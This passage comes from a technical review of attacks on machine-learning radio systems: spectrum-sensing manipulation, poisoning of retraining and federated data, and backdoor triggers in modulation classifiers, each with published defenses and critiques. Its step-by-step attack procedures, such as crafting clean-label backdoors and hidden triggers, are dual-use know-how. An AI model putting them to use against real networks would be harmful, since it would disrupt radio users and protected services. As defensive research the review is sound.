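1. The attacker works out the slot structure by listening for acknowledgements. It can recognize them without decoding them, because each is a short burst between a long transmission and a silence. The time between two acknowledgements is always a whole number of slots, so the slot length is the greatest common divisor of these times. Gaps of 6, 9 and 15 milliseconds would suggest slots of 3 milliseconds.
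2. It trains its own network to predict acknowledgements from its own ten latest power measurements. In the test, this network missed 4 of 95 successful transmissions and predicted success in 8 of the 405 other slots.
3. Whenever it predicts a success, it transmits during the sensing period. The transmitter measures a high power, takes the channel for busy and stays silent.

Under attack, the transmitter used only 3 of the 96 idle slots, which gives a normalized throughput of 3.13%.

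The perturbation is crude compared with those that mislead modulation classifiers. In this layout, the background signal reaches the sensor with about 10 times the power of the noise, and the attacker's signal with about 5 times. The sensor therefore measures about 6 times the noise power in an attacked idle slot, compared with 1 in an ordinary idle slot and 11 in a busy one. An energy detector with a threshold of 4 times the noise power would also mistake the attacked slot for a busy one. An attacker could also block the transmitter without a learned model by transmitting in every sensing period. The learned model lets the attacker transmit in only about a fifth of the slots, which saves energy and makes the attack harder to notice.

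Sagduyu and colleagues compared the sensing attack with jamming the data transmissions. They gave the data jammer as much energy as it would take to transmit in every sensing period. A data period is nine times as long, so the jammer could cover one slot in nine, or about 55 of the 500. That left 40 successful transmissions and a throughput of 41.67%. This budget favors the jammer, because the sensing attack used only about a fifth of it. With the energy the sensing attack actually used, the jammer could have covered about 11 slots and left a throughput of nearly 88%. However, the comparison also assumes that a jammer has to cover the whole data period, while a shorter burst can ruin some kinds of packet.

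All these figures come from simulation. The researchers varied the channel model and the distances only when testing the transmitter's accuracy without an attack. The simulation also treats each sensing period as one measurement, so it doesn't account for the attacker's reaction time. The attacker's prediction depends on the power in the current slot, so the attacker has to listen, run its network and transmit before the sensing period ends. One run of the transmitter's network took 0.31 milliseconds on a small embedded computer, and the attacker's takes about as long. If the sensing period is shorter than that, the attacker must predict from earlier slots alone.

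### Corrupting only the retraining data

A sensor may need retraining when radio conditions change, which gives the attacker another opportunity. The model can change while the sensor stays in service, as in the interference detector for Open RAN that *SAJD* (2025) describes.

In Sagduyu and colleagues' version, the transmitter retrains at regular intervals. The attacker infers when each update happened from sudden changes in the accuracy of its own predictions. It then tries attacks of different lengths to find out how long the transmitter collects data before each update. The attacker transmits in the sensing periods, as before, while the transmitter is collecting data, and stays silent afterwards.

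The labels in the new training data remain correct because the simulation takes them from the background transmitter's actual state. But the measurements are wrong, so the data include many high-power slots labeled "idle". The retrained network recognized 89 of 110 idle slots and misclassified 69 of 390 busy slots as idle. Normalized throughput fell only to 87.27%, including 8 transmissions that succeeded by chance in busy slots.

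Throughput is a poor measure of this damage because much of the harm fell on the background transmitter. The transmitter sent data in 17.7% of the busy slots, up from 0.5%. The attacker caused these misdetections without having to cancel any signal.

| Attack | Normalized throughput | Transmissions that succeed | Slots with a transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 96.94% | 19.60% |
| Transmitting in the sensing period | 3.13% | 75.00% | 0.80% |
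| Jamming the data period | 41.67% | 40.82% | 19.60% |
| Corrupting the retraining data | 87.27% | 60.76% | 31.60% |
| Corrupting the retraining data, then transmitting in the sensing period | 2.72% | 75.00% | 0.80% |
| Corrupting the retraining data, then jamming the data period | 37.27% | 25.95% | 31.60% |

The paper's text gives 5.45% instead of 37.27% for the last combination, but only the higher figure fits the jammer's energy budget.

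### Deliberate mistakes as a defense

The attacker learns from acknowledgements, so the transmitter can mislead it by sometimes acting against its own network's classification, transmitting in some slots classified as busy and staying silent in some classified as idle. It does this in slots where the network's score is far from the decision threshold. The network is most confident in those slots, so a contrary action there gives the attacker the most misleading example. Random mistakes would reduce throughput without misleading the attacker much.

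The next table shows the effect on the sensing-period attack. The last column is calculated from the published throughput and success rates.

| Slots with a deliberate mistake | Successes the attacker fails to predict | Normalized throughput | Failed transmissions in 500 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.21% | 3.13% | 1 |
| 10% | 10.59% | 15.63% | 83 |
| 20% | 35.29% | 41.67% | 99 |
| 40% | 42.67% | 51.04% | 220 |
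| 60% | 69.44% | 76.04% | 331 |
| 80% | 93.22% | 56.25% | 352 |

(The paper prints the second column under "false alarm", but its values without a defense match the text only if the two error columns have been swapped.)

At 60%, the best setting, the defense restored throughput to 76.04%. Above that, the transmitter's own mistakes reduced throughput more than confusing the attacker raised it. But even at 60%, only 18.07% of transmissions succeeded. The transmitter sent data in 404 of the 500 slots, and most of the 331 failures must have been collisions with the background transmitter, so a secondary user could not operate this way in a band with a protected primary user.

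Sagduyu and colleagues suggest a version in which the receiver makes the deliberate mistakes. After a one-bit signal from the transmitter, the receiver withholds an acknowledgement it would normally send, or sends one when no data has arrived. They expect this to mislead the attacker equally well with less interference to others, but report no separate measurements.

Either version of the defense works only if the attacker gets its labels from acknowledgements, collects them while the defense is active, and trusts them. In the simulated layout, the attacker is as close to the background transmitter as its victim is, so it could ignore the acknowledgements and measure whether the channel is idle. Or it could transmit in every sensing period, for which the energy budget in the jamming comparison would be enough. The experiment included neither response, so the 76.04% applies only to an attacker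 who doesn't adapt.

The transmitter can choose its rate of deliberate mistakes without detecting whether there is an attacker. It tries different rates and keeps the one that gives the highest throughput. When there is no attacker, the best rate is zero. The search would need to include a limit on collisions before a secondary user could adopt it.

### Sensors that report to a fusion center

A sensor behind a wall may miss a signal that others receive clearly, so in cooperative sensing many sensors report their measured power to a fusion center, which decides whether the channel is busy and announces the result. The center may take a majority vote or use a trained classifier. It usually also defends against false reports, for example by giving less weight to sensors whose reports often disagree with its decisions.

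Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *When Attackers Meet AI*, designed an attack for someone who controls a few of the sensors. This attacker sees only its own sensors' measurements and the announced decisions. The method, called learning-evaluation-beating, repeats three steps in every time slot:

1. In the learning step, the attacker trains six simple models to predict the center's decision from its own sensors' measurements.
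2. In the evaluation step, it computes how often each model has agreed with the center so far. If the best one has agreed less than 85% of the time, the attacker reports honestly in this slot.
3. In the beating step, it looks for the smallest change to its reports that reverses the best model's prediction. More power nearly always makes a channel look busier, so it searches along one line, up or down, by bisection.

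Besides avoiding wasted attempts, the evaluation step lets the attacker's sensors build a good reputation. While the attacker waits, its sensors combine their measurements and report sensibly, so defenses based on trust give their later reports more weight.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on recorded signals. They placed 20 cheap television receivers in and around a university building and measured 22 channels for 100 hours. Each reading was the average power over 30 seconds. They then added the false reports to these recordings in software. The fusion center used a support vector machine and one of eight existing defenses.

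When the attacker controlled 8 of the 20 sensors, 71% to 90% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the defense, and the center made a wrong decision in 45% to 80% of all slots. Averaged over the defenses, two malicious sensors disrupted 8% of slots, three disrupted 19%, six disrupted 40% and ten disrupted 72%. Five malicious sensors outdoors disrupted 43% of slots, while five indoors disrupted only 17%, probably because the center relied less on sensors with poor reception.

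These large effects are not all due to the learning. Against a support vector machine without a further defense, learning-evaluation-beating disrupted 85% of slots, while an older attack in which the malicious sensors coordinate their false reports disrupted 84%. The learning attacker succeeded in 95% of its attempts, compared with 84% for the older attack. Its main advantage is that fewer attempts fail, which gives a defense less to detect. A drawback is that the models took about 500 slots, or a little over four hours, to settle.

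Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote might resist the attack better than the support vector machine if most sensors are honest, though it is less accurate in normal use. They also count missed detections and false alarms together, so it is unclear how many of the disrupted slots would have led to interference with a television broadcaster.

### Limiting the influence of small groups

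The same researchers' defense doesn't try to identify the malicious sensors. Instead, it prevents any small group from deciding the outcome. For each group of sensors, the center estimates how often it could reverse the decision by changing that group's reports alone. Luo and colleagues call this the group's decision-flipping influence. A group of k sensors out of n may have an influence of at most

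δ = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−c₁(k − n/2)</sup>) − c₂ (d<sub>1</sub> + … + d<sub>k</sub>).

The first part grows with group size and reaches one-half when the group contains half the sensors. With 20 sensors and c₁ = 0.5, it allows one sensor an influence of about 1%, four sensors 5%, and eight sensors 27%.

The second part lowers the limit for sensors whose readings have changed since training. Each d is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, here those of a sensor's training readings and its recent readings. A large gap may mean that the sensor is sending false readings or that its surroundings have changed, and either is a reason for the center to rely on it less. If a group exceeds its limit, the center reduces the group's weight to δ.

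Twenty sensors can form more than a million possible groups, but checking only the 6,195 groups of up to four sensors worked about as well as checking larger ones.

Adding the limit to a trust-based defense reduced the share of disrupted slots from 45% to 9.5% with eight malicious sensors, and from 6% to 1.3% with two. By itself, the limit lowered disruption from 85% to 27%, while four earlier defenses lowered it to between 31% and 38%. Without any attack, the limit raised the error rate from 0.2% to 0.8%.

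The attacker in these tests kept learning from the center's decisions, so it could partly adapt to the defense. But Luo and colleagues did not design an attack specifically to keep the second part of the formula small by keeping each sensor's distribution of readings stable. The paper also gives the two constants in both orders, once as c₁ = 0.05 and c₂ = 0.5 and once reversed. This matters for anyone repeating the experiment, because with c₁ = 0.05 a single sensor could have an influence of up to 39%.

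### Detection by distance to the decision boundary

An attacker who makes the smallest change that reverses a decision leaves the altered reports just past the classifier's decision boundary, while honest reports are usually farther from it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics*, use this difference to test for attacks. They criticize the influence limit for the computation it requires and its effect on normal sensing, and try to detect the attack without changing how the center decides.

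The center first needs the distance from each set of reports to its boundary. DeepFool can estimate this, but Zhao and colleagues use a faster method. If the signal and noise follow a standard statistical model, the best possible boundary is flat, and a formula gives the direction perpendicular to it. The center moves the reports in that direction until the neural network's decision changes, then finds the crossing by bisection. Each step takes 2.41 milliseconds, compared with 5.26 for DeepFool. DeepFool needs fewer steps on average, so the total time is only about 42% lower. Either method is fast enough, since each reading takes 30 seconds.

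The center then compares the distribution of distances from a group of recent slots with the distribution from training, again using the largest gap between the two curves. It raises an alarm if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The test data came from 20 television receivers on a university campus, with the attack again added in software. When seven sensors were malicious and attacked in every slot, the detector flagged 97% to 99% of 25-slot groups, with false alarms in less than 1%. With three malicious sensors, the detection rate was about 80%.

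Detection was much weaker when the attacker skipped some slots:

| Slots per group | Time to collect them | Smallest gap that raises an alarm | Detected, 10% of slots attacked | 30% attacked | 50% attacked | 100% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 minutes | 0.51 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 48.3% |
| 25 | 12.5 minutes | 0.33 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 27.2% | 97.4% |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 0.16 | 1.6% | 48.5% | 98.9% | 100% |
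| 200 | 100 minutes | 0.12 | 1.5% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |

The third column, calculated from the test's formula, explains the pattern. For a group of a slots, the gap must exceed about 1.63/√a. If an attacker alters a share ρ of the slots, the distribution of distances is a mixture,

(1 − ρ) × honest + ρ × attacked,

and its gap from the honest distribution cannot exceed ρ, apart from random variation. Someone who attacks fewer than a third of the slots will therefore usually escape a test on groups of 25. A larger group lowers this limit but delays the alarm.

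Zhao and colleagues reply that infrequent attacks do little damage, but that depends on who suffers from the errors. Their attacks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reversed the decision about 42% of the time, so attacking 10% of the slots would make about 4% of the decisions wrong. A secondary user would hardly notice false alarms at that rate, but the same rate of misdetections could be unacceptable for a naval radar, which sensors are allowed to miss only 1% of the time.

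They also argue that an attacker cannot imitate honest distances, because it would need to know the other sensors' reports and the center's weights. This rules out an exact match, but the attacker only has to stay below the gap that raises an alarm. It could try to do this by changing its reports by more than the minimum in some slots. The experiments did not test such an attacker.

The influence limit improves each decision but doesn't detect attacks. The distance test detects an attack somewhere in the last 25 or 200 slots, but it doesn't identify which decisions were wrong or which sensors sent false reports.

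### Jointly trained sensors

In federated learning, a newer form of cooperation, each radio trains a copy of a common network on its own recordings and sends only the updated weights to a center, which averages them. The recordings, which may reveal where a device has been, stay on the device.

Federated spectrum sensing also lets a malicious radio corrupt the common network. In *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*, Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who train on false labels. Labeling channels "busy" would keep other users away, and labeling them "available" would cause collisions. Attackers can falsify the labels for all channels or only for chosen ones.

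Most defenses discard updates that differ from the majority. But the center typically asks only some of the radios for an update in each round, so attackers who are a minority overall can still outnumber the honest radios in some rounds. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the center picks ten radios at random, the attackers will have a majority in about one of every 21 rounds.

SSVax, a defense by Pham and colleagues, rejects any incoming update that resembles known examples of malicious updates, rather than judging updates by what the majority of radios send. The center produces these examples by imitating an attack on a small set of recordings with trustworthy labels, which it can collect with the primary user's help. Pham and colleagues report that the defense works on both synthetic and real recordings, even when a large proportion of the radios are malicious.

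The defense assumes that the center is honest and that attacks come from devices that send updates. It does not cover an attacker who transmits during the sensing period. Because the system relies on energy detection to correct the labels that each radio gives its own recordings, such an attacker might cause honest radios to learn from idle channels labeled "busy".

### Sensors in open radio access networks

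Small programs help run an Open RAN network, and some of them detect interference. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) considers a malicious program that operators have installed alongside the others. If its access rights are too broad, it can read and alter the shared data the interference detector depends on.

The malicious program first records the detector's inputs and decisions and trains a surrogate on them. Time is the main constraint, because the control loop takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second, while computing an FGSM perturbation for one spectrogram took 1.4 seconds on one surrogate and 4 seconds on another. Computing a new perturbation each time would make the attacker miss 64.5% of the spectrograms with the first surrogate and 87.5% with the second. Gajjar and colleagues therefore use a universal perturbation, which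 the program only has to add to each spectrogram.

With the best surrogate of a different architecture, a universal perturbation lowered the detector's accuracy to 37.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A surrogate with the detector's own architecture lowered it only slightly further, to 35.8%. On a working LTE and 5G testbed with a real jammer, the attack stopped the detector from reporting the interference. The base station then kept a fixed modulation and coding scheme instead of adapting it, which increased transmission errors and reduced throughput.

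This is stronger evidence of practical harm than the simulated sensing attacks provide, because the researchers measured the effect on an operating network. However, only the jammer's signal crossed a real channel, not the perturbation. The perturbation was also large. It could change each spectrogram entry by up to 0.5, probably half the full range of values, and at a limit of 0.2 the detector was still 89.2% accurate. Adversarial training and distillation increased the perturbation needed but did not stop the attack. Restricting which programs may write to the shared data would block this route, but it would not protect the detector from perturbations sent over the air.

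## Poisoned training data and backdoors

The attacks on modulation classifiers described so far change the signals a trained classifier receives. An attacker who can influence the training data can instead make the classifier itself unreliable. This takes more preparation, but the attacker may later need only a fixed, weak pattern and not have to compute new gradients.

### How attackers reach the training data

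Anyone who collects signals over the air also records whatever other transmitters send on the same frequency. An attacker can therefore alter a dataset just by transmitting at the right time, as Sagduyu and colleagues did with the retraining data of a simulated spectrum sensor. Labels are harder to alter this way, because whoever makes the recordings normally takes the labels from the transmitter's settings.

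Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019) warn in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker who tampers with a public or crowdsourced dataset can later mislead any system trained on it, without knowing anything about the network.

A developer may also pay a cloud company to train a network, and a dishonest employee there can alter the signals, the labels and the training procedure. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) study this threat in *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*. Pretrained models carry a similar risk. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines it for networks that identify individual transmitters. Because training a large network is expensive, developers may download one and add a small classifier of their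 own. An attacker can tamper with a clean model and republish it as an improved version.

Some receivers retrain while in service. Wu and colleagues simulate neural receivers that keep learning from the pilot symbols in each transmission. An attacker can corrupt this training data by transmitting a perturbation at the same time as the pilots.

### General damage and backdoors

Wu and colleagues study what they call an availability attack, in which the attacker tries to make the receiver fail on all inputs. In their simulations, poisoning made receivers much worse at adapting to fast-changing channels, especially receivers whose earlier training had prepared them to adapt from only a few pilots.

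Jointly trained classifiers can be poisoned too. In *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023) let some participating devices add evasion perturbations to their own training signals. A single device using low-power perturbations harmed the shared modulation classifier, and the damage grew with the number of such devices. In *Federated Learning with Dual Attention for Robust Modulation Classification under Attacks*, Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) counter such poisoning by using attention to weight each participant's influence on the shared model. On a real-world dataset, their method did better than existing ones both with and without an attack.

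If poisoning lowers a classifier's overall accuracy, an operator can notice by testing it on signals with known modulations. A backdoor is designed to pass this test. The classifier works normally until a signal contains the attacker's trigger, and then it gives the label the attacker chose. Evaluating a backdoor therefore requires measuring both accuracy on clean signals and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered signals that receive the attacker's label.

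### A phase rotation as the trigger

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's trigger is a rotation of the whole signal in the IQ plane by a fixed angle θ. Each IQ sample (I, Q) becomes

(I cos θ + Q sin θ, −I sin θ + Q cos θ).

The main experiment used 16QAM and 8PSK signals from a public simulated dataset with 128 IQ samples per example. The attacker rotated some of the 16QAM examples, relabeled them as 8PSK and put them back in the training set. To use the backdoor, the attacker transmits 16QAM with the same rotation.

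With 100 poisoned examples, more than 90% of the rotated 16QAM signals were classified as 8PSK at every SNR shown. The paper describes these as 10% of all examples, but they are 10% of the 1,000 examples of one modulation at one SNR and only 5% of the 2,000 examples of both modulations. Even with 400 poisoned examples, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of a classifier trained on clean data. At low SNRs, some of the attack's success probably doesn't depend on the trigger, since a classifier that can barely distinguish the two modulations will mislabel many 16QAM signals anyway.

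No signal in this experiment crossed a real channel, and a real channel could hide this trigger. The channel adds its own rotation φ to the trigger's rotation θ, so the receiver sees a total rotation of φ + θ. If φ is equally likely to take any value, so is φ + θ, and rotated 16QAM would look exactly like ordinary 16QAM. The network would then have no trigger to learn. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu note that the attacker does not need to know the channel, but this can be true only if the channel's phase is fairly consistent across the data.

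A defender could try to create this randomness by rotating the training examples. When Davaslioglu and Sagduyu did so, accuracy on clean signals at 10 dB fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals. They concluded that the defense reduced accuracy too much, but they did not report how well the backdoor still worked. This loss may be avoidable, since a network that Flowers and colleagues trained to tolerate steady rotation kept its accuracy on unperturbed signals.

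The wrong labels are another weakness, because someone who computes a statistic such as the average of |x|⁴ for the training examples may notice that some labeled "8PSK" look like 16QAM. For ideal constellation points with an average power of 1, this average is 1 for 8PSK and 1.32 for 16QAM, and rotation changes neither value.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, designed their backdoor to pass this kind of check. Their attacker wants VT-CNN2 to label 8PSK signals as BPSK, and prepares the data as follows:

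1. Add a trigger to an 8PSK example. The trigger consists of random values on 40 consecutive IQ samples and zeros on the other 88.
2. Run the result through a trained VT-CNN2 and record its feature vector, the network's internal description of the signal.
3. Take a BPSK example and use projected gradient descent to find a small change p that brings its features close to the recorded ones:

 minimize ‖f(x<sub>BPSK</sub> + p) − f(x<sub>8PSK</sub> + t)‖², with every entry of p at most δ,

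 where f gives the features and t is the trigger.
4. Put the changed BPSK example in the public dataset, labeled as BPSK.

The poisoned examples are correctly labeled, and the trigger itself never appears in the training data. A network trained on them still learns to associate features like those of triggered 8PSK with BPSK. During the attack, a separate emitter transmits the trigger on top of another transmitter's 8PSK signal.

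Huang and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples, 150 clean BPSK examples and 250 clean 8PSK examples at each SNR. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the data and 40% of the BPSK class, which is a large share for an attack meant to stay hidden. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time at every SNR, and errors on clean signals were rare above about −5 dB.

These results depend on conditions that favor the attacker. The attacker computes features with a pretrained VT-CNN2, and the victim fine-tunes the same type of network. The simulation assumes that the channel does not alter the trigger. The paper does not report the trigger's power relative to the signal or its effect on an unpoisoned network, so ordinary interference from the trigger may account for some of the errors. The claim that the poisoned examples would pass a statistical check was not tested and is inferred from the small size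 of p and the appearance of the constellations.

Tang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on over-the-air recordings of 24 modulations at an SNR of about 30 dB. The attacker controls the training and optimizes the network and the trigger together, with a penalty on the trigger's size. The trigger changes at most a tenth of the 1,024 IQ samples in an example.

In the version with false labels, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was 92.1% to 92.5%, compared with 92.5% for a network without a backdoor. Poisoning 1.4% of the training data, or about 1,100 examples, was enough. These made up roughly a quarter of the examples with the target label after poisoning, so a defender who examines one label at a time would have many poisoned examples to find.

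A second version leaves the labels unchanged. The signal's usual features are then enough to predict the label, so training does little to make the network rely on the trigger. Tang and colleagues therefore add another small perturbation during training to obscure those features. The attack's success rate was again at least 99.5%, but the combined change had nearly eight times the power, at about −10.5 dB relative to the signal instead of −19 dB.

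These tests added the triggers to recorded samples of signals that had already crossed a real channel. They assume that the attacker has malware on the receiver that adds the trigger at this stage.

### Distortion from the power amplifier

A trigger could also enter the signal before anyone records it. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2025) create one with the transmitter's power amplifier. An amplifier reproduces a signal accurately only up to a certain amplitude and clips anything higher. Clipping is common in OFDM, which sends data on many narrow subcarriers at once, because the subcarriers occasionally add up to a high peak.

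The attacker finds IQ samples with amplitudes between 0.9A and A, where A is the amplitude above which the amplifier clips, and raises them just past A so that they are clipped too. The trigger is the difference between the amplifier's output with and without this change. It varies from signal to signal and resembles distortion that the amplifier normally produces. The simulated receiver applies a correction for clipping distortion, but enough remains for the network to learn the trigger.

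Salmi and Bogucka trained VT-CNN2 on 10,000 simulated OFDM symbols, each combining 128 subcarriers, with 11 modulations. With 5% of the symbols poisoned, their new attack succeeded about 95% of the time at 8 dB. The phase-rotation attack needed 12% poisoned symbols to match that rate, and an attack based on two random vectors needed 15%. The new attack's success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 dB. The poisoned network's accuracy on clean data was within about 2% of an unpoisoned network's.

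Salmi and Bogucka present physical poisoning as more practical than breaking into a protected dataset, but their procedure also changes the labels of the manipulated samples. An attacker who controls the transmitter might be able to change the labels if they come from the transmitter's log, but one who can only tamper with the amplifier's input could not.

Activating the backdoor is even harder. The attacker doesn't know the exact distortion, so it probes the amplifier, trains a network to imitate it, and transmits the predicted trigger while the legitimate transmitter sends its signal. The legitimate signal passes through a simulated fading channel, but the paper's formula adds the trigger to the test signal without modeling a separate channel from the attacker. Salmi and Bogucka justify this by citing Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's result that fading does not affect triggers. In that earlier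 work, however, the trigger was a rotation that traveled with the signal. A trigger from another antenna would have its own loss, phase and delay, so the 95% does not show that the attack would work over the air.

### Choosing where the trigger goes

Salmi and Bogucka's second paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), uses explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a network's decision. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already used such methods against transmitter identification, with an attacker who did not have the network's gradients.

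Salmi and Bogucka divide each OFDM symbol, which is 640 IQ samples long, into 10 or 20 windows. They replace random sets of windows with windows from other signals and measure how much the target modulation's score changes when a particular window is present. The average change estimates the window's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of one player's contribution to a team's result. They put the trigger in the window with the highest average.

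The trigger's shape is a weighted sum of the median of the target modulation's signals in that window and the direction in which those signals vary most. The trigger is 15 to 24 dB weaker than the signal in the window. The attacker adds it before transmission and changes the labels of the altered samples.

The paper calls the attack black-box because the attacker has only the training data. But computing Shapley values requires a network's scores, so the attacker would also need a surrogate model or access to the target's outputs.

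The attack succeeded against a convolutional network 68.7% of the time at −16 dB and 80.3% at 16 dB. The better of two earlier attacks succeeded 41.4% and 80.5% of the time at those levels, so choosing the position helped mainly with weak signals. A fully connected and a recurrent network were about equally vulnerable, and clean accuracy remained close to normal for all three. The signals passed through a simulated Rayleigh channel.

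The "poisoning ratio" of about 4% used in the comparison is the share of IQ samples altered within a symbol, not the share of training examples altered. Salmi and Bogucka calculate it as 20 out of 512, but 20 is the number of windows, and their windows contain 32 or 64 samples, so even this ratio is unclear. The paper does not report how many training examples were poisoned, so the efficiency of its attack cannot be compared with that of the power-amplifier attack.

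### A backdoor in a pretrained model

Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who backdoors a pretrained model without knowing what task the victim will use it for. The model turns each signal into a list of numbers, and the victim later trains a classifier on these lists. The attacker retrains the model so that clean signals produce nearly the same lists as before, while each of eight noise triggers produces its own fixed list. Any classifier the victim adds will assign each fixed list a label, which is usually wrong for the signal.

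The tests used Wi-Fi and LoRa recordings from five datasets, with triggers about 22 dB weaker than the signals. The backdoored models mislabeled 73% to 99% of signals carrying a trigger. The same triggers lowered the accuracy of models without the backdoor by less than 6 points, so the backdoor caused most of the errors. On signals without triggers, the backdoor usually lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, and by about 5 at worst. The attacker could not choose the wrong labels in advance, and the eight triggers produced between two and eight different ones. As in Tang and colleagues' tests, the signals had crossed a real channel but the triggers had not.

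### Which defenses found which backdoors

Defenders have mostly borrowed their methods from image recognition. One such method, activation clustering, examines the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. Genuine and poisoned examples may receive the same label for different reasons, so their activations may form separate groups.

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger itself by computing, for each label, the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to other signals. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the network may contain a backdoor. The method measures this difference with an anomaly index and treats values above 2 as suspicious.

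STRIP tests each incoming signal by mixing it with several others. A clean signal's label should change often across these mixtures, while a strong trigger keeps forcing the same label. STRIP measures the variation in labels as entropy, and low entropy indicates a trigger.

The table gives the published results. The last two rows are earlier attacks that Salmi and Bogucka used for comparison.

| Backdoor | Activation clustering | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
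|---|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu) | Caught, over 98% accuracy | – | – |
| Hidden (Huang and colleagues) | Caught | – | – |
| Optimized trigger (Tang and colleagues) | – | Missed | Missed |
| Pretrained model (Zhao and colleagues) | – | – | Mostly missed |
| Power amplifier (Salmi and Bogucka) | Missed | Missed, index 0.92–1.13 | Missed, confidence below 54% |
| Explanation-guided (Salmi and Bogucka) | Missed, 8% detected | Missed, index 0.92–1.13 | Missed, confidence 54% |
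| Noise at random positions | Mostly missed, 29% detected | Missed, index 1.1 | Missed, confidence 60% |
| Two random vectors | Caught, 72% detected | Caught, index 2.6 | Caught, confidence 95% |

The 98% in the first row comes from a method that needs examples already known to be poisoned, which a defender who merely suspects an attack doesn't have. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu compressed the activations to two or three dimensions and trained a support vector machine to separate clean from poisoned examples. They also tried a simpler test that needs no known poisoned examples and looks for activations far from the median. It could not reliably find the poisoned examples when there were 48 per label, though the difference between clean and poisoned examples was clearer with 480.

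Huang and colleagues' version doesn't need known poisoned examples. It divides all the examples that share a label into two clusters. At 18 dB, the 8PSK examples stayed together, while the examples labeled BPSK split in two. Smaller triggers were harder to detect but made the attack less reliable. The large share of poisoned examples probably helped the defense.

The power-amplifier backdoor scored only 0.07 on a measure of how well clusters separate, where a successful detection should exceed 0.4. Salmi and Bogucka explain that the distortion spreads across the subcarriers and looks natural to the network. The test may also have been too weak, because they describe clustering clean and triggered test signals together without first sorting them by label. The signals covered 11 modulations, so the two main clusters could reflect differences between modulations.

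Their explanation for Neural Cleanse is more convincing. Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed pattern to add to every signal, whereas the amplifier's distortion depends on the signal. But the explanation-guided trigger is a fixed pattern, and the two papers still report the same range of anomaly indices, entropy gap (0.02) and confidence (54%). Separate experiments with different triggers and signals are unlikely to agree so closely, so these figures need an independent check.

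Removing a backdoor has received less attention than detecting one. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, further training on clean signals improved clean accuracy but usually left the backdoor working. Attack success fell slightly in only one model, a fairly small one, after this training had updated 60% of its weights.

### Why adversarial training may leave a backdoor in place

Adversarial training may not remove backdoors, even though it teaches a network to keep the same label when an example changes slightly, and a trigger is a change to the input. There are two reasons for this.

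The trigger may be larger than the changes used in training. Rotating a signal x by θ moves it a distance of 2 sin(θ/2) ‖x‖₂, which corresponds to a PSR of

4 sin²(θ/2).

Rotating a signal by 10 degrees is equivalent to adding a perturbation with about 0.03 times the signal's power, or −15 dB. Training against all perturbations up to −20 dB would cover rotations of less than 6 degrees but would not directly constrain larger ones. A rotation is easy to overlook because it leaves the signal's power and shape unchanged, even though it is equivalent to a strong added perturbation.

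The other problem is that adversarial training relies on the labels in the dataset. If a triggered 16QAM example is labeled 8PSK, the network learns to give that label to all nearby inputs too, which can make the backdoor more stable.

The experiments on this question used images, and their results depend on the trigger. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues trained networks on poisoned photographs. When the trigger was a small checkerboard patch, training against brightness changes of up to 12 levels out of 255 left the attack's success rate at 100%. A limit of 16 levels removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training against small shifts in pixel positions worked better, with 3% attack success and 84% clean accuracy. When the trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, training against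 brightness changes of up to 4 levels cut attack success from 98% to 5%.

Other studies also disagree about whether adversarial training weakens backdoors. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), it lowered a backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), adversarial training made three image networks more robust to PGD but did not weaken the backdoor, even though the trigger was itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that several earlier studies found that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a network more vulnerable to backdoors.

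Gao and colleagues also trained against brightness changes and pixel shifts together. This reduced the average attack success rate across seven backdoors to 2.4%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. A radio version might combine weak additive perturbations with rotations and amplifier distortion, but none of the radio studies covered here tested this. The defender would still have to guess which kinds of change an attacker might use as a trigger.

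## Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common defense against evasion attacks, though it is an uncertain remedy for backdoors. The defender attacks the network during training and trains it to label the attacked signals correctly.

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training signals small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the most damage possible to each signal:

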